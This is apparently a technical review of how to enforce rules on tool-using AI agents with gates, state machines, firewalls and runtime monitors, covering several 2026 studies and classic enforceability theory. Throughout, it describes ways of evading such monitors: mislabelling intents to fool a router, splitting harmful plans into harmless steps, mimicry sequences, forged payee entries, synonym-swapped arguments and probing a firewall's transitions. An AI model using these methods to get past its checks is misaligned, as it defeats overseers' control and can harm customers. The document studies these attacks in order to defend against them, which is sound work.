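Other experiments suggest that the collapse is not a general effect of reasoning. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-text answers with answers in JSON and three other formats. The ten models it tested on mathematics, science, logic and writing included Qwen3-8B, which is close in size to SDOF's router. The table shows the average change in Qwen3-8B's accuracy when it had to use one of the four formats instead of free text. Each column compares the model's results within the same mode.

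| Task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | −5 points | +2 points |
| Mathematics | −8 points | +1 point |
| Logic puzzles | −11 points | +1 point |

With reasoning on, the format no longer reduced the model's accuracy. Without reasoning, most of the loss came from the instruction to use a format rather than from software that masks disallowed tokens. Lee and colleagues found that structured answers were usually shorter than free ones, and that correct answers most often became wrong when the format changed their length a lot. A model that reasons first works out the answer before fitting it into the format.

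Across 72 comparisons with six open models, reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11, eight of them on logic puzzles. Writing a free-form answer first and reformatting it in a second call led to significant losses in only two comparisons, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to function calls, where the format carries part of the meaning. The same caution applies to a router that outputs a label for a program to act on.

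The collapse in SDOF's test could have a cause specific to its setup. A router that learned to write a label immediately may do badly when its prompt asks for an explanation. The model might also reach its length limit before it gives the label, or the program that reads its output might extract a label mentioned in the reasoning instead of the final answer. These problems need different fixes, and a developer could tell them apart by inspecting the failed outputs. Until then, the result supports testing a router in the exact mode in which it will run, but it doesn't show that routers should avoid reasoning.

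### Why full blocking does not measure the router

In most of the recruitment test, the system recognised intents by string matching, or looking for fixed words or phrases in a message. This works well when a message plainly names the forbidden operation, because the state machine then receives the correct intent. The 22 blocks therefore mainly show that the gate applies its rules when it receives the correct intent.

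An attacker would try to give it the wrong one. Let c be the share of illegal requests that receive the correct label, and assume that the gate blocks all of these. Let b be the share of mislabelled requests that it blocks anyway, for example because a precondition fails. Then:

share blocked = c + (1 − c) · b

If the test messages are plainly worded, c is close to 1 and the system blocks nearly everything, whatever the value of b. If an attacker's wording reduces c to 0.8, the share blocked could be from 80% to 100%, depending on b. The recruitment test can't be used to estimate b, because it contained few if any mislabelled attacks.

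The router's 80.9% also cannot be used as c. It measures complete answers on a different, fixed set of examples, whereas an attacker can adapt the wording, as in Zhang and colleagues' attacks on routers.

SDOF offers some protection against a wrong label. The intent determines which skill the system runs, so a disguised request for a job offer that is labeled "send an update" starts the messaging skill instead of the offer skill. The attack succeeds only if the messaging skill can do what the attacker wants. In the refund machine, by contrast, the label "staff override" opens a state in which the agent can call the payment tool. The three misses in the recruitment test show the limit of SDOF's protection, because a broad skill can serve a forbidden purpose even when its label is accurate.

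The researchers did not measure separately how much the router contributed to the recruitment results. They could do this by running the same scenarios with string matching, with the trained router and with correct labels supplied by hand, keeping the stages and preconditions unchanged. The run with correct labels would show what the gate misses when every request is routed correctly, and comparing it with the trained router's run would show how much misrouting worsened the results.

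The test would also need several versions of each illegal operation: a plain request, an honest request in unusual wording, a false claim of authority, and a text that an attacker has revised after seeing earlier attempts fail. This would require far more than 22 cases. Even for a fixed population of attacks, it takes about 300 independent attempts without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

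## Can harm be done without leaving the permitted paths?

The agent can still do harm even if the shop removes the "staff override" label and its router never makes a mistake. Every refund would then go through the eligibility check, and every session would follow a permitted path, which is a sequence of calls that the machine allows from start to end.

A permitted call can still do harm through its arguments. The machine allows `look_up_order` in *identified* but puts no guard on the order number, so a customer who has passed the identity check could have the agent fetch a stranger's order and read out the delivery address. A guard that compares the order's owner with the verified customer would stop this, but only if the developer anticipates the problem. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that rechecks its conditions at the moment of a database write. It let through no unsafe writes for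 the hazards its conditions covered, but it missed all five hazards they did not cover.

Calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above £50. A customer could claim £45 back on a £90 order today and another £45 tomorrow, and the second session would begin in *start* with no record of the first. To detect this, the gate needs a running total that is kept between sessions.

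The purpose of a request is harder to check. Someone who knows a former partner's login details could use them to ask the agent where the partner's latest parcel went. The calls, arguments and results would be the same as if the account's owner had asked, so a guard that checks only these cannot distinguish the two sessions.

### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, studied harmful combinations of subtasks in systems where one model, the orchestrator, splits a request among other agents. In one scenario, an employee asks for a cloud dashboard of live customer account data that board members can view on their own devices. The orchestrator plans to extract the records, reformat them, and publish them with regular updates. Each step is routine, but together they put personal data in an external workspace without the data protection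 agreement that company policy requires.

The researchers had a language model write requests for 14 such scenarios. In ten of them (71%), the plan broke policy even though every subtask passed all the safety classifiers. A better classifier for single steps would not help, because it would correctly pass steps that are harmless on their own.

As a defence, Ahad and colleagues had a language model judge the whole plan before any agent started work. Combined with fixed rules about data flow, this judge detected all ten attacks, but that score follows from the definition, since a scenario counted as an attack only if the same judge had called its plan unsafe. The judge also accepted all eight harmless control requests and five acceptable plans that another model had wrongly flagged. These results are more informative, although the numbers are small.

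A state machine can also catch some combinations. It could enter a state called *has read personal data* after the first step and disallow external publishing from then on. But this would block publishing an unrelated chart too, because the order of the calls does not show whether the published data came from the records.

### The precedent in intrusion detection

Security researchers faced the same problem with ordinary programs in the 1990s. A running program uses operating system services through system calls, such as `open` to open a file, much as an agent calls tools. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) proposed detecting break-ins by learning which short sequences of system calls a program normally makes.

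Their method slides a window along a recorded trace and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. They give this example of a normal trace:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

If the method looks three places ahead, the database records, for example, that `read` or `getrlimit` can come directly after `open`. If a new trace has `open` in place of the second `mmap`, four of its 18 pairs of calls are missing from the database, a mismatch rate of 22%.

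Forrest and colleagues tested this mainly on sendmail, a mail program that runs with high privileges. They sent 112 test messages covering its normal uses. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, so the program's behaviour was very regular. With a window of six calls, the successful attacks they tried had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%, while further normal use produced almost no mismatches.

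The method ignored the arguments of system calls. In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) explain that they wanted a monitor light enough to watch every running program in real time. The 1996 paper also names attacks that the method would probably miss. In one, an intruder uses another person's account, like the former partner in the shop example.

**Imitating normal behaviour.** Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked when an attacker could do harm without causing any mismatch. Let A be the set of traces that the detector accepts and M the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists if and only if the two sets overlap:

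A ∩ M ≠ ∅

A detector that examines six calls at a time is a finite-state machine whose state is the last five calls. The set M is usually large, because an attacker can pad the harmful calls with others that have no effect, but a finite-state machine can often describe it too. A standard algorithm combines the two machines and searches for a trace that both accept. This took less than a second in Wagner and Soto's experiments.

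They applied the search to a detector descended from the 1996 work and a published attack on a file-transfer server. The first search found no overlap, because the attack used some calls that never appeared in normal traces. After they replaced those steps with others that did similar damage, the search found a sequence with no mismatches. They confirmed that the database would accept it but did not build a working attack, and they tested only one program and one detector.

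Wagner and Soto suggested that detectors should also monitor arguments. This helps, but it isn't always enough. *A practical mimicry attack against powerful system call monitors* (2008) describes a way to evade even monitors that have access to the value of nearly every argument, but not to the data that programs read and write.

According to the 2008 retrospective, imitation was difficult in practice because the attacker had to inject code into the program and know what was normal on that particular machine. Normal behaviour varied widely. Only 29% of the sequences for a printing program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also appeared in the profile from the University of New Mexico. An attacker who targets an AI agent can plant text requesting extra calls instead of injecting code, but the agent may refuse or fail to follow a long sequence exactly.

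Developers can use the same search to find mistakes in their own machines. For the original refund machine, they could define M as the set of traces that call `issue_refund` without first calling `check_eligibility`. The search would return `verify_identity` followed by `issue_refund`, the "staff override" path that a test against the diagram cannot reveal. However, the search can only find harm that can be described as a pattern of tool names, so it cannot detect that a customer is lying.

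### Praetor

Dang's firewall, Praetor, applies the idea from 1996 to AI agents and adds checks on arguments. It builds its machine from verified harmless sessions in four steps:

1. It creates a state for each tool name together with up to three tool names that came before it. A call to `send_email` after `read_ticket` and `write_summary` thus has a different state from a call to `send_email` at the start of a session.
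2. It adds a transition between two states if a harmless session moved from one to the other.
3. It prunes the machine by removing states that harmless sessions left fewer than three times, and repeats this until no such state remains. It then removes any state that the agent can no longer reach.
4. For each remaining transition, it works out which arguments to allow.

The software must differ from the printed pruning rule, presumably by exempting final steps. The printed rule would remove the last step of a session because it has no successor, then the step before it, and so on until nothing was left of a workflow without loops. But the machine for a customer-service agent with 15 tools kept 450 states and 620 transitions.

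By design, Praetor permits more sessions than those recorded. Suppose the recordings contain the sequences A B C D E F and X B C D E Y, where each letter is a tool. Both reach the same state, E preceded by B, C and D, so the machine also allows A B C D E Y. This lets honest users combine familiar steps in new ways, but it lets attackers do so too.

**Argument guards.** Praetor has a different kind of guard for each type of argument:

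- A number must lie within the observed range, widened by 5% of the value at each end.
- A value from a fixed set must match one that appeared in the recordings.
- For free text, the embedding must be close enough to the average of the embeddings in the recordings.
- Sensitive text, such as an argument whose name ends in `_path`, must match a recorded value exactly.

Like other rules learned from traces, these guards reflect what was usual in the past. If past refunds ranged from £10 to £200, the numeric guard would accept anything from £9.50 to £210, including a £150 refund on a £30 kettle. The refund machine's own guard would block that refund because it compares the amount with the order's price.

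Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated attacks on agents, with 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack in each scenario. The comparison system, Aegis, checks each call without considering the sequence, though it also tracks how often events occur. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in three structured scenarios: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration.

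| Kind of attack | No firewall | Aegis | Praetor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 86.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Indirect injection | 78.1% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Data theft in several steps | 89.5% | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool poisoning | 68.3% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Memory manipulation | 72.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 79.0% | 12.8% | 2.2% |

Most of Praetor's advantage comes from multi-step data theft, where the order of the steps matters most. Without those attacks, the averages would be about 7.3% for Aegis and 2.8% for Praetor. In the customer-service scenario, 42% of the theft attempts used a tool that the agent never normally called, so a plain list of allowed tools would also have stopped them.

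Praetor did worse with agents that work in less predictable ways, because their state machines have to permit more. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent, which brought the average over all five scenarios to 5.6%.

The state machine rarely blocked legitimate work at first. Two of 100 harmless tasks failed, although with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 7%. With 5,000 recorded sessions instead of 500, the failure rate fell to 0.2%. But when Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools, 24% of harmless tasks failed. After people reviewed and approved 350 new sequences, an estimated nine hours' work, the rate fell to 3.8%.

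In another experiment, Dang joined parts of known attacks onto harmless openings to make 1,000 new sequences. Only 14 fitted the machine's structure, and the argument guards stopped all 14. With so few attempts, this result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 23%. A determined attacker would also start from permitted sequences, as Wagner and Soto's search does, rather than hope that a spliced one fits.

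The structure is fairly easy to discover. A simulated attacker who could make 100 test calls in each state and see which ones the firewall blocked found 88% of the allowed transitions, including those to all the most valuable tools. The attacks still succeeded only 1.2% of the time, because the arguments they needed were too unlike the recorded ones. Dang concludes that the argument guards are the main defence.

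The guards for free text are also the weakest part. When Dang used a program that swaps words for synonyms to disguise malicious arguments, 18% of 500 variants got through. A similarity guard accepts any text close in meaning to what it has seen, and a small change in meaning can be enough to do harm. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments reduced the rate to 0.4%, assuming the list of those arguments was complete.

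All of this depends on clean recordings. If an attacker can influence the agent while the shop is recording sessions, the attacker's path may become part of the machine. Dang therefore recommends recording in an isolated test environment.

### What a fixed window forgets

For each new call, Praetor takes account of only the last four tool names. If each state contains a tool and the w tools before it, the structural check has this form:

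allowed(next tool) = f(last w + 1 tool names, next tool)

Two sessions with the same last w + 1 names therefore get the same treatment, whatever happened earlier.

Suppose the shop adds a tool called `track_parcel` that anyone can use without an identity check. Some verified customers track four parcels and then ask about an order. Some guests track four parcels and leave. The learned machine records them like this:

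| Person | Calls so far | State |
|---|---|---|
| Verified customer | `verify_identity`, then `track_parcel` four times | `track_parcel`, preceded by three more |
| Guest | `track_parcel` four times | `track_parcel`, preceded by three more |

The guest and the verified customer are now in the same state. Verified customers have often called `look_up_order` from there, so the structural check would let the guest call it too. The argument guards might still block the call, but the machine no longer records who passed the identity check.

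A wider window only delays the problem, because for any w, w + 1 calls to `track_parcel` are enough to push the identity check out of the window. The refund machine stays in *identified* no matter how many parcels the customer tracks, because that state records the result of the check. A finite-state machine can retain a fact for a whole session if the developer makes it part of the state.

A window also limits how far the machine can count. If harmless sessions sometimes contain five calls to `read_ticket` in a row, the fifth call leads from a state back to itself, so the machine must allow any number of further calls. Dang gives the example of an attacker who makes the agent read a hundred tickets to collect information, and suggests limiting the rate of such calls.

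Widening the window makes more harmless tasks fail. In Dang's tests, the share that failed rose from 2.0% at w = 3 to 3.2% at w = 4 and 7.1% at w = 5. Fifteen tools give at most 15⁴ = 50,625 combinations of four names, but up to 759,375 combinations of five. Most never occur, but the recordings are still spread over more states, and pruning removes more legitimate ones.

Dang chose w = 3 partly because of tests with attacks designed to exploit the order of calls. The attacks succeeded every time at w = 1, 45% of the time at w = 2 and never at w = 3. However, each attack began with only three harmless calls, which fit inside the window, so the result is little evidence about attacks with a longer opening.

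Researchers similarly found that the 1996 method needed a window of at least six calls to detect every attack in their data, and for years nobody knew why. *Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) traced the number to a single recorded attack, in which the shortest sequence that never occurred in normal use was six calls long. The six-call minimum therefore depended on the attacks in the data, and a different attack could have required a longer window.

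### Rules about the whole session

Rules written in temporal logic can refer to any earlier event in a session. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on recorded runs without operating any agent. They used metric first-order temporal logic, which can express the order of events, refer to particular payees or files, and set time limits. They checked the recordings against the rules with the existing program MonPoly.

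They began with five general rules, for deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. Each has the same form:

for every action a: risky(a) ⇒ approved(a) at some earlier point

The recordings came mainly from AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o and from STAC, which contains 483 attacks in which a chain of ordinary tool calls leads up to a harmful one.

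| Recordings | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Attacks in STAC | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

A gate that blocked these calls would interfere with almost a third of harmless runs, though the study did not measure how many tasks would fail. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking calls. The share of runs flagged varied widely by setting. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because customers use a banking agent to move money.

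The temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results. AgentDojo contains no approvals, so every risky action broke a rule, and a simple list of risky tool names would have flagged the same runs. The researchers identified actions and approvals by looking for words in tool names. Their word list included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also appears in "slack", so calls to `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and switched off the rules for the rest of the run. Correcting this error and a related one raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%.

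AgentDojo contains no approvals because the user sends only one message, at the start, before the agent has proposed any action. STAC has more user messages, but only three of its 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful step. Approvals are common in τ-bench, where the user gives permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

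None of the attack collections record real times either, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. Under one rule, an agent may export data if the user consented less than 24 hours earlier. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after. This shows that the logic can express the rule, but not how often the rule would prevent harm.

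The researchers propose that future recordings include twelve fields for each event. These include the tool, the action, the time, where a value came from, which approval applies, the state before and after, and how much the source can be trusted.

Rules about the session's history were more useful when the recordings contained the necessary facts. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three tool calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, while in the other it pays an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. A machine that tracks only tool names cannot distinguish the two runs.

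The researchers therefore wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the account data. A similar rule for emails flags recipients who have not appeared in a directory or calendar.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing message without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
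| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

These false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless email runs. However, in recordings from 22 models, the payee rule reduced false alarms for 20 and made no difference for the other two.

The rule depends on the source of each payee's details, and an attacker may be able to forge that source. Kekatos and colleagues added a line to each flagged run that made the attacker's account or address look like an entry in a directory. This made the attacker appear known in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged email runs. The monitor accepted any text in the right format, so the forgery did not have to deceive the language model.

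They then changed the rule to trust a value only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the forged lines worked, and the rates for real attacks and harmless runs stayed the same. Both versions of the rule give the same results when nobody forges anything, so a test without an attacker cannot show which one is safe.

The stricter rule still relies on the bank's records. An attacker who can alter them could add a payee, which a genuine lookup would then return. The rule also treats anyone who has ever paid money into the account as a known recipient, whether or not the user trusts them. Like NOMOS, it would allow a payment the user never requested if the recipient was familiar.

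## Which rules can a state machine enforce at all?

A gate cannot enforce every rule, even if the router makes no mistakes, nobody forges a record, and the tools report exactly what they have done. It has to decide on each call when the agent proposes it, using only the information it has stored about the session so far.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property forbids something, as in "the agent never pays a refund before the eligibility check has succeeded". A trace that breaks this rule does so at one particular call, and nothing the agent does afterwards can repair it. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, as in "every customer whose order qualifies eventually gets the refund". No finite trace breaks this rule beyond repair, because the next call could still be the payment, however long the customer has waited.

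The exact definitions below follow *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) and cover infinite traces as well as finite ones, as if a session could go on forever. P(σ) means that the trace σ obeys the rule, and σ′ ⪯ σ means that σ begins with σ′.

safety: for every trace σ, if ¬P(σ), then there is a finite σ′ ⪯ σ such that ¬P(τ) for every τ with σ′ ⪯ τ

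liveness: for every finite trace σ, there is a τ with σ ⪯ τ such that P(τ)

The finite trace σ′ in the first definition is a bad prefix, meaning that every continuation of it violates the property. `verify_identity` followed by `issue_refund` is a bad prefix for the eligibility rule. A liveness property has no bad prefixes.

| Rule for the refund assistant | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before a successful eligibility check | safety | the first unchecked refund completes a bad prefix |
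| At most one refund per order | safety | the second refund completes a bad prefix |
| Every eligible order gets a refund eventually | liveness | the refund can always come later |
| Every eligible order gets a refund within ten calls of the check | safety | the tenth call without a refund completes a bad prefix |
| Every eligible order gets exactly one refund | a combination | "at most one" is safety, "at least one" is liveness |

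Every rule about single traces combines a safety property with a liveness property, as the rule in the last row does. A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property, as in the fourth row.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can do nothing except stop it. Such a monitor knows the past of the current run. It does not know what the program will do next or what it would have done with other inputs. Schneider derived three conditions that any enforceable rule must meet:

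- The rule judges each run separately, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no continuation repairs it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to reject the run at some definite point.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

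In one of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, a seller's program may do nothing after a customer pays except deliver the service. This is a safety property, and a small automaton can enforce it, but the program also obeys the rule if it stops after payment and never delivers the service. The stronger rule that service always follows payment is not a safety property, so no such automaton can enforce it. Similarly, in *refund open* the refund machine can block a wrong refund but cannot make the agent issue the right one.

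This limit also applies to Agent-C's "After" rules. Agent-C only checks that the session can still satisfy every rule. A pure liveness rule can always still be satisfied, so this check can never make an agent close a file it has opened.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. Suppose the shop promises that no customer waits more than 24 hours for an approved refund. A violation happens at a definite moment, but the gate cannot prevent it by blocking calls, because time passes anyway. Schneider makes this point about a maximum waiting time in seconds and notes that the same limit in execution steps is enforceable, because the monitor can stop the steps. The gate could enforce the ten-call deadline in the table by allowing only `issue_refund` as the tenth call. If the agent then stops without making that call, the customer has not received the refund even though the trace contains no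 violation.

Schneider's result implies that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once, so the shop can write one small machine per rule and let a call through only if every machine allows it. The result also implies that a monitor for a stricter rule enforces any weaker rule that follows from it, though it may stop runs the weaker rule permits, and in the extreme case it stops every run.

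### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by two requirements. It is sound if its output always obeys the rule, and transparent if it doesn't change any run that already obeys the rule. Transparency excludes trivial solutions, such as enforcing "every payment is eventually confirmed" by blocking all payments, which leaves none to confirm.

It has been proved that monitors that can only accept an action or halt the program can enforce exactly those safety properties that meet two modest conditions: an empty run must satisfy the property, and a program must be able to decide whether any given finite run satisfies it.

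They then considered a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action and insert it later. To enforce the rule about confirmation, it holds back each payment while signaling to the program that the payment has gone out. When the confirmation arrives, the monitor releases both the payment and the confirmation. If no confirmation ever comes, it never releases the payment. The monitor's output therefore always obeys the rule, and it outputs in full any run that already obeys the rule, even though the rule is not a safety property.

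Under the same two conditions, edit automata can enforce every renewal property. A rule is a renewal property if, for every infinite trace σ:

P(σ) ⇔ infinitely many finite prefixes of σ obey P

The proof describes a monitor that stores actions until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them. If an infinite run obeys the rule, the monitor can do this infinitely often, so it eventually releases every action. If a run breaks the rule, the monitor can do this only finitely many times, and the actions it releases form a finite run that obeys the rule. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

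A small change to the rule about confirmation puts it out of reach again. Suppose that each payment needs its own confirmation, and that the calls arrive in this order:

pay₁, pay₂, confirm₁, pay₃, confirm₂, pay₄, confirm₃, …

Each payment is confirmed within three calls, so the infinite trace obeys the rule. But from the first call onwards at least one payment is always unconfirmed, so the only finite prefix that obeys the rule is the empty one. The monitor would therefore never release any of the calls it stores. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern for resources that a program opens and must eventually close, where an edit automaton can enforce the rule only if there is a single resource.

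Edit automata also rely on holding back an action while letting the program continue as if it had happened. This works only if nothing outside the monitor has to react to the action. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot hold back an email and still let the program read the reply.

### When a payment cannot be taken back

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates in front of tools whose effects are irreversible. Such a gate must immediately allow each proposed call, block it or replace it with another, based on the calls executed so far, the proposed call, and a fixed list of yes-or-no facts. Ray's first theorem assumes that these facts are always correct, and he treats judges that make mistakes separately, with statistical methods.

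Theorem 1 concerns any rule P that at least one trace obeys. It states that a deterministic gate with a given kind of memory and guards can enforce P soundly and transparently if and only if:

1. P is a safety property, and
2. an automaton with the same kind of memory and guards can recognise the good prefixes of P, which are the finite traces that contain no bad prefix.

A gate can enforce a safety property P by running the automaton that recognises P's bad prefixes alongside the agent and blocking every call that would complete one. A blocked call has no effect, so the automaton stays in its current state. The executed trace therefore never contains a bad prefix, and since a safety property can be broken only through a bad prefix, the gate is sound. It is also transparent, because a trace that obeys P has no bad prefixes and so the gate blocks none of its calls.

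**From a gate to the conditions.** Suppose that some gate enforces P although P is not a safety property. Then there is a trace x that breaks P even though each of its finite prefixes could continue in a way that obeys P. Let an agent propose the calls of x one after another:

- Before call number t, assume that the gate has allowed all the earlier calls of x.
- Some trace z obeys P and has the same first t calls as x. Transparency forces the gate to allow every call of z.
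- The gate has seen the same history and the same proposal in both cases, and it is deterministic, so it allows call t of x as well.

By induction, the gate executes all of x, which violates P. This contradicts the assumption that the gate is sound, so P must be a safety property.

The gate can serve as the automaton that the second condition requires. It reads a finite trace call by call, and the trace is rejected as soon as the gate refuses or alters anything. A good prefix has a continuation that obeys P, so transparency requires the gate to let it through. Soundness requires the gate to refuse the call that would complete a bad prefix.

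Ray's printed definition of soundness is too weak for the first part of this argument. It requires only that the executed trace contain no bad prefix, and x has none. Under that definition, a gate that allows everything would count as enforcing every liveness property. The proof works if soundness requires an infinite executed trace to obey the rule itself, which is closer to the definition Ligatti and colleagues use.

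The theorem explains why no gate can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed" if payments are irreversible. Suppose the agent proposes `pay`. If the gate blocks the call, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed the payment next, so it isn't transparent. If it allows the call, the agent may look up orders forever without confirming, and the gate can't undo the payment.

Replacing the call does not help, because a different action would alter the honest agent's session and an equivalent payment would raise the same problem again. Ray shows with a similar proof that random decisions do not help either. An edit automaton can enforce the rule only because its model lets it delay the payment.

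A developer can instead choose a safety property that serves part of the same purpose. For example, the variable `pending` in the gate's pseudocode prevents the agent from making another call while the outcome of the last one is unclear. This limits the shop to one unresolved payment per session, but it cannot make the payment service respond.

### What finite memory cannot count

The second condition of Theorem 1 depends on the gate's memory. The rule "never more refunds than approvals" is a safety property, because any violation occurs at a specific refund, the first to exceed the number of approvals. But no finite-state machine can enforce this rule exactly.

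To see this, take any machine with n states. Feed it n + 1 different sequences, consisting of no approvals, one approval, two approvals and so on up to n. There are more sequences than states, so two of them must end in the same state. Call their numbers of approvals i and j, where i < j, and let the agent now request j refunds in each case:

- after j approvals, the rule permits all j refunds
- after i approvals, the rule permits only the first i

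The machine is in the same state after i approvals as after j, so it responds to the same calls in the same way. It therefore either allows too many refunds after i approvals or blocks a legitimate one after j. No number of extra states removes this limit, whereas one extra state could have recorded the identity check lost from Praetor's window.

A single counter solves the problem. It goes up by one with each approval and down by one with each refund, and the gate blocks refunds while the count is zero. A machine with 51 states can replace the counter if the shop never has more than 50 unused approvals at a time, but it has to refuse a 51st. Every real counter has some upper limit, because computers have finite memory. Schneider lets his automata have infinitely many states for rules such as those about a running total, but remarks that the security policies of real systems seem to need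 only modest storage.

Other rules fit into finitely many states but need far too many of them. Suppose that an agent may make at most three transfers to each of ten recipients. For each recipient the machine must distinguish zero, one, two and three past transfers, so the number of states is:

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

Redesigning the machine cannot reduce this number of states. Suppose two histories differ in the number of transfers to some recipient, with a in one and b in the other, where a < b. A further 4 − b transfers to that recipient would exceed the cap in the second history but not in the first, so the two histories must lead to different states. With 100 recipients, the machine would need about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ states, whereas a program with counters would need to store only 100 small numbers.

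This growth also limits model checking, in which a program looks for rule violations in every state a system can reach. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce rules for agents, finds that model checkers can handle complex rules about the order of events, but that the number of states becomes extremely large at realistic task sizes.

Practical systems therefore add registers, which store values such as an account number, and counters. For example, a policy in *Tether* (2026) forbids an agent to upload any file that it has copied from a certain list of servers and not rewritten since. A state called *has copied the list* would not be enough, because the monitor must track which files are copies. With n files, each either a copy or not, a plain machine would need 2ⁿ states. A program can instead keep a list of file names, adding a name after each copy and deleting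 it after each rewrite. The logic that Kekatos and colleagues used for their payee rule has a similar advantage, since one formula can apply to every payee.

Ray's automata have a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers, and counters that belong to keys, such as a recipient or an order number. A key that the gate has never seen starts at zero. The shop could use this to stop the customer who claims £45 twice on a £90 order to avoid the £50 limit. The key is the order number, and the gate allows a refund without a manager's approval only if:

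spent[order] + amount ≤ 50

For a daily limit, the counter's key combines the recipient and the date. Each day produces a new key, so the counter never needs resetting, but the date has to come from a clock the agent cannot influence.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a running total helps. In its calendar task, each disclosure was permissible by itself, but the user had consented to only a limited amount in total. Without a guard, Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 sessions. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose still left 20 such sessions. A guard that added up the disclosures left none, and it did not block anything in 120 harmless sessions. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

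### Checking the rules in advance

Counters make a rule set harder to check before use. A developer would at least like to know whether the rules can ever block anything. One early NOMOS condition for Slack, for example, could never block anything. In automata terms, this means checking whether any sequence of calls leads to the forbidden state.

For a plain finite-state machine, a program can answer this by following every transition from the start state. Ray's Theorem 6 shows that no program can answer it for all rule sets once they may use two counters that go down as well as up and that guards can test for zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, very simple computers with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. There are three types of instruction:

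- Add one to a counter and go to another line.
- If a counter is zero, go to one line. Otherwise subtract one from it and go to a different line.
- Halt.

Minsky machines can carry out any computation, so no program can determine for all of them whether they halt. Ray turns any Minsky machine into a rule set. The states are the machine's line numbers, a call named `tick` carries out the current instruction, and the line with "halt" is the forbidden state. A second call, `safe`, leads to a state where the agent may do anything, so the agent can always obey the rules. The rule set can block a `tick` if and only if the Minsky machine halts. Therefore, no program can determine for every rule set whether it ever blocks a call, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

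The theorem does not make these rules hard to enforce, because at each call the gate only carries out one transition and checks whether it leads to the forbidden state. The theorem shows that no single method can analyze every rule set with two such counters, though a method may still work for some of them.

Theorem 7 describes a restricted class of rule sets for which the question has an answer. The main restrictions are:

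- Counters never go down.
- A guard may compare a counter, or a counter plus the amount in the call, with a fixed number, but never with another counter.
- In a rule with a counter for each key, a call names one key and can read or change only the data for that key.
- Separate rules do not read each other's memory.

Within these limits, the question is in PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The search may take exponentially long in the worst case, but it always finishes with the right answer.

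Two simplifications make this possible, and the cap of three transfers to each of ten recipients shows how they work. First, once a counter has passed the cap it can never come back, so the analysis can treat four transfers, five transfers and a thousand as the same value. For a counter n and a largest fixed number C in the rules, it replaces n with:

min(n, C + 1)

Here C is three, which leaves five values, from zero to four. Second, the recipients do not affect one another. If a sequence of calls exceeds the cap for one recipient, it still does after the developer deletes all calls that name other recipients. The analysis therefore needs only one recipient and five values instead of a million states, and its answer is exact for any number of recipients.

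The restrictions allow many ordinary rules. Ray shows that these include authentication before access, spending caps for each recipient, daily quotas, and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked permission. At runtime, the gate's time per call grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored keys, but its memory grows with every new key.

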